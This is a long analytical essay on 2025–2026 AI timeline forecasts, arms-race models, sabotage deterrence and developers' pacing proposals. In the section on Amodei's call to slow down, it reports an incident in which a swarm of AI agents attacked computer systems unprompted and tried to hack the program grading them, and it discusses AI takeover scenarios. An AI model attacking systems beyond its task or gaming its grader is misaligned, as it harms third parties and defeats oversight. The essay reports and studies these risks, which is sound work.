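For each milestone with several entries, the forecasts moved to later dates during 2025 or to earlier dates during 2026. The difference between Lifland's 2030 forecast for the superhuman coder and his mid-2032 forecast for the Automated Coder is not an exact measure of how far his views moved, because the superhuman coder has to be much more productive.

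The revisions also had different causes. AI Futures Project said in December 2025 that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new evidence had. In April 2026, the main cause was evidence about new AI systems. The November change came mostly from a single report about one company.

### The November 2026 update

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's assessment, the annual rise in Anthropic's combined benchmark score had increased from about 15 points to about 29. The AI Futures Project gave even more weight to METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues reported that the 1.7-fold speedup they attributed to AI was five months ahead of AI 2027.

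The five-month lead can be consistent with the finding that reality was behind the scenario, because it concerns only how much AI speeds up AI progress, while the scores of 65% and 75% average over many things, including revenue and benchmark results. In February the team thought AI's effect on AI progress was one of the areas where reality was behind. If both assessments are right, the feedback loop strengthened very quickly during 2026.

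Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra benchmark point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
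| Extend Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |

The taste calculation gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. It assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, so the forecast does not depend on a runaway feedback loop. The calculation based on benchmark points gives December if the staff's reports of their own productivity are accurate. It gives July if AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, because the speedup must then have grown faster.

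The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it allows for further acceleration. In its typical simulation, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later, because simulations that fit both figures usually have slower growth.

All the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even their most aggressive August forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given this speedup less than a 4% chance, and they tried to work out why but reached no firm conclusion. They said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent.

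The six methods are not independent evidence for the conclusion, because several use Anthropic's internal figures and the filtered model starts from the 1.7-fold speedup. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speedup were only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that gain, the AI-driven speedup would be 1.24-fold, about the level the forecasters used for May. The figure would also be lower if, as Tadepalli argues, much of the acceleration came from extra experiments.

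A simple calculation shows how much depends on the quality of METR's evidence. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 4% chance that the speedup is at least 1.7 and a 96% chance that it is lower. If METR's findings are five times as likely when the speedup really is that high, the forecaster should raise the 4% to about 17%:

0.04 × 5 / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 17%

Raising the probability from 4% to 50% would require findings 24 times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. METR's public data alone are probably too ambiguous for that, and readers can't check the evidence Anthropic removed. A forecaster could also reasonably decide that the model had been overconfident and that its initial 4% was too low. The filtered model leaves out both judgments, so its February 2027 date is best treated as conditional on the 1.7 being correct. The extrapolations that point to late 2027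 or mid-2028 require less trust in the model, but they still depend on what Anthropic and its staff report.

### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

A much larger group of forecasters gave very different dates a few months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between April 20 and May 11 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labor and outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

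The institute asked for the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century lowers their chance by 2050 to about 40% and moves their date with even odds to roughly 2057.

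These dates don't directly contradict the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That system only has to be good at AI research, and a company could use it internally without selling it. The panel's milestone also covers the work of accountants and lawyers, and requires a commercial product at a reasonable price. Someone could consistently expect automated AI research in 2027 and the panel's AGI many years later, especially if they expected a lack of chips to stall the software loop.

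TED-AI is a closer comparison. It has to match top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The AI Futures forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The different definitions can explain only part of a gap of more than twenty years. Most of it probably comes from disagreement about how quickly AI will improve after it automates AI research.

The panel's near-term forecasts have already proved too cautious. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported that Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028. Eight hours is only about 1.4 doublings away from Mythos Preview's result. Even at METR's slow long-run rate of one doubling every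 196 days, the horizon would reach eight hours around the end of January 2027, unless Mythos Preview was far above the trend. This error is a reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because time horizons measure only a small part of what the panel's definition requires.

### Responsive or unreliable?

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project also changed their minds. According to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, many people shortened their timelines in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then made them longer than they had originally been in the second half of the year. Over the same period, Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. In 2026, he moved back towards expecting faster progress.

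Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI moved later after AI 2027, then returned close to where it began. His median was 2028 when AI 2027 was published and the end of 2030 in January 2026. By November 2026, his team gave roughly even odds that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they could make that change now. Several revisions in a row towards later dates, followed by several towards earlier ones, could happen by chance, or could mean that forecasters were reacting to each piece of evidence too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes this second criticism of the response to METR. He thinks forecasters should have made much of the change months before, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress.

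Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, who once argued for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

Some swings in forecast dates are hard to avoid when growth is exponential, because a small change in the growth rate can move a distant date by years. The forecasters' revisions were also much smaller than their stated ranges. In December 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085, so moving the median from 2032 to 2030 is a small change. The forecast of less than 4% for the November speedup is a more serious problem, because its range was probably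 too narrow.

The best evidence that Kokotajlo adjusts his forecasts to new data is that he said beforehand what would change his mind. In December 2025, he wrote that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and that he was waiting for better data on coding uplift. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The benchmark trends continued, and he moved his dates earlier. The December 2025 revision is better evidence of unreliability, because it mostly corrected the earlier model.

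Steady forecasts aren't necessarily more reliable. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their answer from nine months before, on a ten-point scale, but they still underestimated time horizons. The AI Futures forecasters have changed their dates more, but they explained each change, and their near-term predictions have been more accurate. Their forecasts are a useful summary of the current evidence, though the dates will probably move by a year or more again.

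The November forecast also depends on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, and forecasters have a poorer record on political decisions than on technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and finds that the technical predictions held up while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo argues that extending trends worked well for predicting AI capabilities but helps little with politics, which increasingly affects what developers do. A Superhuman AI Researcher might therefore arrive later than 2027 even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

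## How developers are expected to compete

The November forecasts for 2027 assume that developers go as fast as they can. Competition is the usual reason for expecting this, since a company that slows down to make its AI safer may lose to one that doesn't. This pressure depends largely on how close the rivals are and how much they mind losing.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winning team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

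A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also the value it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking the leader is therefore not worth the risk as long as:

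s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't provoke the other team:

leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the other team could win with a safety of almost 0.3. This would be worth about 0.3 to that team, compared with 0.1 for letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can choose a safety of 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 also helps, because the leader can then choose a safety of 0.5 with a lead of 0.2.

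Real enmity could be high. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implies an enmity of at least 1. They worry that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

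### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know only their own capability, or nobody's. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give for an enmity of 0.8. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a higher μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 3 | 5 teams, μ = 3 |
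|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Only its own | 63% | 80% | 12% | 40% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing, even about themselves. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting precautions would win the race or only make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard it was to build powerful AI. Public benchmarks and forecasts have since made developers much better informed.

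More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues therefore generally favor merging teams, and suggest building trust and sharing technology to reduce enmity. These aims can conflict, because teams that share their work to build trust also learn how close the race is.

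### What the model leaves out

In the model, every team has the same enmity towards every other. The model leaves out how the race unfolds and includes only a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Capabilities never change, so no team speeds up, steals a rival's work or signs an agreement. Precautions are always purely a disadvantage, although a more reliable AI might also be more useful. The teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking.

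*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops another assumption, that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. In its model, two states each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C, which can be much more than 1.

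In a simplified version, the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races against a pausing rival always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone can expect 0.85 − 0.15 × C. If C is 1, this is 0.70, so racing is better. If C is 5, it is 0.10, so pausing is better, provided the other state pauses too. If the other state races, pausing gives it the victory without preventing the catastrophe. So if both states fear catastrophe enough, it is in their interests to stop racing, but each has to trust the other to stop.

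The full model has two further outcomes. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues find that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, when the winner gains a lot, and when both are confident that superintelligence is possible. Forecasts of a fast takeoff could make leaders more confident that superintelligence is possible and that the winner would gain a lot, but might also make them more afraid of losing control.

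Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, citing expert statements and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence about what governments will do, because the model depends on how national leaders see the risk, and they may see it very differently from the public. The model also leaves out the difficulty of checking whether a rival has paused.

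### How acceleration widens a lead

If AI speeds up research, a lead of the same length represents more progress. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of another. At the ordinary pace, customers might hardly notice the difference between their systems. If AI makes the leader's algorithms improve 25 times as fast, two months equal more than four years of progress at the ordinary pace.

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues give the leading American company, OpenBrain, a research multiplier of 25 for August 2027. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10, so it would need five months to match what OpenBrain does in two. The gap is mainly due to China's shortage of chips. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. By November, DeepCent is three months behind.

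Such a gap might not last. If DeepCent went through the same acceleration two months after OpenBrain, the difference in ability would be largest while progress was fastest, then shrink as OpenBrain neared the limits of software or ran short of chips for experiments. A short lead would therefore decide the outcome only if the leader used it in time, for example to disable its rival's project or military. But Hendrycks and colleagues think the advantage could last for years or indefinitely. If acceleration soon fades, as many sceptics expect, a large gap may never open.

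Even the possibility that one country will get superintelligence first could be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons when only one country has them, and argues that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it right away, perhaps to change a foreign regime without bloodshed. A country that expects to be three months late could accept defeat, try to negotiate, or do something drastic, such as attacking data centers. In AI 2027, Chinese hawks want to act against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centers.

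In the 2013 model, the leading team takes more precautions when its lead is larger. OpenBrain doesn't do this in the race ending, where it keeps using Agent-4 when it is two months ahead. In November its lead is longer and China offers major concessions for a treaty, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. The 2013 model assumes that teams know their chance of causing a disaster, while OpenBrain's leaders have convinced themselves that they have fixed the problem and so see no need to use their lead to be careful.

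### How rivals catch up

The fastest way for a developer to catch up with a rival is to steal its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. In AI 2027, Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They can take a weaker model early or wait for a better one, by which time they may no longer be able to break in. They wait for Agent-2. OpenBrain then closes many of its fast internet connections, so that copying the much larger Agent-3 would take more than three months.

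Ideas are harder to protect than model weights, because employees can explain many of them in conversation. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and a spy passes its research secrets to Beijing until August. Even with stolen ideas and weights, its Chinese rival DeepCent progresses at only half of OpenBrain's pace because it lacks chips.

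Rivals can also catch up legally. In one scenario by Özcan and colleagues, competitors hire researchers from the leading company and learn how its breakthrough works. Four months later, an American company that publishes its models' weights has an equally good system. oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, says that open models consistently come close to the best private ones within months.

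Another method is to train a model on the answers and written reasoning of a better model. *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports evidence that Chinese companies used the reasoning of American models to improve Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The researchers called this evidence "suggestive but inconclusive".

A company can prevent this kind of copying by keeping its best models to itself. In AI 2027, OpenBrain says Agent-2 is too dangerous to release, but it also wants to use the model for its own research. Astral Codex Ten expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend their resources on going faster. Developers of open models would then have less to copy just when the leading systems were improving fastest. Governments and outside safety researchers would also know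 less about what the company had built. In AI 2027, Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before OpenBrain deploys them, but OpenBrain counts only public releases as deployment, so the institute doesn't see the company's best models.

Internal models also make it hard to measure the gap between the United States and China. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, could match models like Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested it had largely disappeared. Anthropic, which argues that democracies must stay ahead, sees a substantial American lead in compute but a much smaller one in model quality. Comparisons of public models understate the lead of any company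 that holds back its best ones, and that error would grow during an acceleration.

### What happens when people play it out

In a tabletop exercise, players rather than scenario writers choose what each side does. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, review 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between 2020 and 2024. A game takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, representing governments such as China's and companies such as OpenAI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

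Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Companies told governments that they took safety seriously, but often gave it a lower priority internally. Agreements to slow down usually needed pressure from governments, and even then players often deceived one another. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Conflicts over Taiwan were common and could disrupt the chip supply, but the disruption slowed AI progress without stopping it.

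In the games, several teams often reached extremely powerful AI at about the same time. This differs from the 2013 model, where only one team can win, and from AI 2027, where OpenBrain stays ahead. American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own countries, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winners from deploying their AI. The organizers became more worried about war as they ran more games. They also came to accept the idea of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

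These findings are impressions from a structured interview with the three lead organizers, not a count of how often each event happened. The game also makes a race likely, because its rules have players compete for advanced AI, and one of its purposes is to teach people about catastrophic risks. Real leaders would have advisers, elections to win and much more than an afternoon to decide. The games are better evidence that mistrust can ruin an agreement than that governments would go to war over AI.

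### Is there really a race with China?

All of these models and games assume that the United States and China are racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, considers the story of a race towards decisive superiority a "dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors traced how American technology companies have used this story, and one of the four describes their work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

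The story has been useful to companies that want contracts or less regulation. In 2017, according to the article, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a proposed California law on safety testing would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan's opening sentence, which Lawfare quotes, describes AI as a race for "global dominance".

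China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention general AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project. AI 2027 predicted that the pooling would begin in mid-2026, but its forecasters acknowledge that this and other predictions appear wrong.

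Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors worry that believing in a race could help create one. If American officials announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese officials have more reason to race, and their response then seems to confirm the original claim. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said that its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. In the terms of the 2013 model, talk of a race can raise enmity, and therefore the risk, without changing anyone's capabilities.

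The evidence that China is not racing is good but incomplete, because governments don't publish all their plans and companies can race without instructions from the state. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. However, Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. In a June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and notes that neither has any meaningful regulation. Even if there were no race with China, American companies would still compete with one another.

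Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position between these views. They think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. In their view, a race could end with a Chinese victory, a war, or humans losing control of AI. They see war as a risk partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength and both could enter a conflict expecting to win.

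### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to make racing pointless. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Less than two months before their paper appeared, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The paper, by contrast, warns that an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence would probably lead to extreme escalation.

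They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country is about to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. They therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a country that expects this has little reason to start. The attacks could become more severe in steps:

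1. Spies read the developer's messages and find out what it is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage training data, weights or chips, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation, because attacking a large AI project is much easier than defending it. Putting data centers deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave them exposed to insiders and hackers. To keep the standoff stable, they want countries to agree on what each kind of attack means, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous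 projects from ordinary AI services. They expect the standoff to buy time for such measures but not to last forever.

AI 2027 assumes that sabotage is harder. After the theft of Agent-2, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its main data centers from outside networks. This outcome is only a guess, but it describes a real weakness in the proposal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better surveillance and security could make secret sabotage increasingly infeasible. Countries would then have to rely on threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

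Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents for sabotage, such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, but adds that a standoff is stable only if both sides have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. A software intelligence explosion would be hard to see from outside because it needs no new buildings, and developers can switch the same chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. If the explosion took only months, a rival would have little time to notice it, decide that it had become dangerous and choose a response. A false alarm could also start a conflict.

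Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because countries couldn't verify it, yet their own proposal requires much of the information that verification would. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to allow inspections, which a voluntary promise does not. That might work if both sides are equally vulnerable, but a country that believes its data centers are secure has less reason to let inspectors in. A country that can't tell whether its sabotage would work may also attack earlier to be safe.

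## How developers have acted as acceleration arrived

Most theories about AI races were written before anyone had measured an acceleration. By late 2026, developers' behavior provided some evidence to compare them with. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed training its next one from November to January, which companies racing without any restraint would not have done. But both companies kept improving their models quickly, and Anthropic hid much of the evidence about how it was doing so.

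### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, to reach the threshold Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

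In early November, Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version of its assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR had earlier thought the models of mid-July might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic is close enough to the threshold that the exact wording matters. METR's best guess was a doubling, but a speedup of only 1.3 times would not have surprised it. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is less than two, but the policy seems to require only that AI be a plausible cause of the whole doubling. Tadepalli's argument about extra experiments raises a harder problem, because Anthropic could attribute the progress from those experiments to AI or to compute, and only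 progress attributed to AI would count towards the threshold. The word "expect" makes the threshold easier to reach, because a company that expects its pace to double has already met the first condition. There is therefore little difference between "may imminently meet" and meeting it.

Anthropic wrote this threshold and also judges whether it has crossed it. A share filing is a slightly better source than a company's blog because investors can sue over misleading statements, but the risk of being sued also encourages companies to mention anything that might happen.

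### Amodei's call to slow down

Two months before the filing, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, named after a platform where developers share models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

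Amodei thinks it made little sense to pause in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology through bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He believes even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm this.

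He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

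The American government responded mainly with a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump opposed working with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

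### Two weeks, six weeks and ninety days

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to assess risks, let others test and audit their models, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit speed in two ways. Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and they could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

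Anthropic also took some of these steps voluntarily. It delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident prompted this. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

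Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait that Anthropic offers absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 km/h. He assumes that once AI is improving itself, it needs six more generations to become extremely dangerous, which he considers optimistic. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 12 weeks.

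Even 12 weeks is too high an estimate of the delay, because the company can keep using its previous model for research while it waits. If the new model would have made research twice as fast, a 14-day wait costs only the seven days that the company would have saved:

| Waiting period | Delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Delay if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
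| 14 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A waiting period therefore slows progress most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when a runaway loop is most likely. Its main benefit may be giving evaluators time to examine a model before that model starts designing its successor. Two weeks is very little time for that, and Amodei calls the two-week wait an experiment and a "first small step".

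The six-week delay is more substantial, because at twice the old pace, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as three months did before. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the model they start training in January will probably be better than the one they would have started in November.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman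 wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI favors perplexity, which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and that other techniques mostly use that intelligence. Predicting the next line of a program, for example, is much easier for a model that can work out what the program does.

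Suppose a model predicts two fragments of text, giving the correct first fragment a probability of 50% and the correct second one 12.5%. The product is 6.25%, the same as if the model had given each correct fragment 25%. Perplexity is one divided by this typical probability of 25%, so here it is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which here is about 1.39.

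The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some of OpenAI's figures, which come from testing models on private code kept out of their training data. Converting them into perplexity and probability gives:

| Models | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
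| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First models to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

Models with only slightly different losses can evidently be very different, but a company can't tell from the loss alone which abilities a model will have. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted the loss at which any particular ability would appear. A developer could therefore set a limit and find out too late that it was too loose.

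Perplexity still has an advantage over limits on training compute, which don't account for improvements in algorithms. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who made this point in a comment (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). If AI speeds up research mainly by finding ways to get more out of the same chips, the resulting models could stay under a compute limit while their perplexity kept falling.

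### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its initial training. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he wrote that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks that a complete pacing system would have to mitigate.

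The main weakness of a limit on loss is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good answers. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Before its acceleration, Anthropic needed about a year to make that much progress. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress in between.

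Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap would leave unaffected. Among reasoning models with public weights, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for private models, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, so halving it would only undo the acceleration. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to private models, and companies facing a cap would probably put more effort into the stages it didn't cover.

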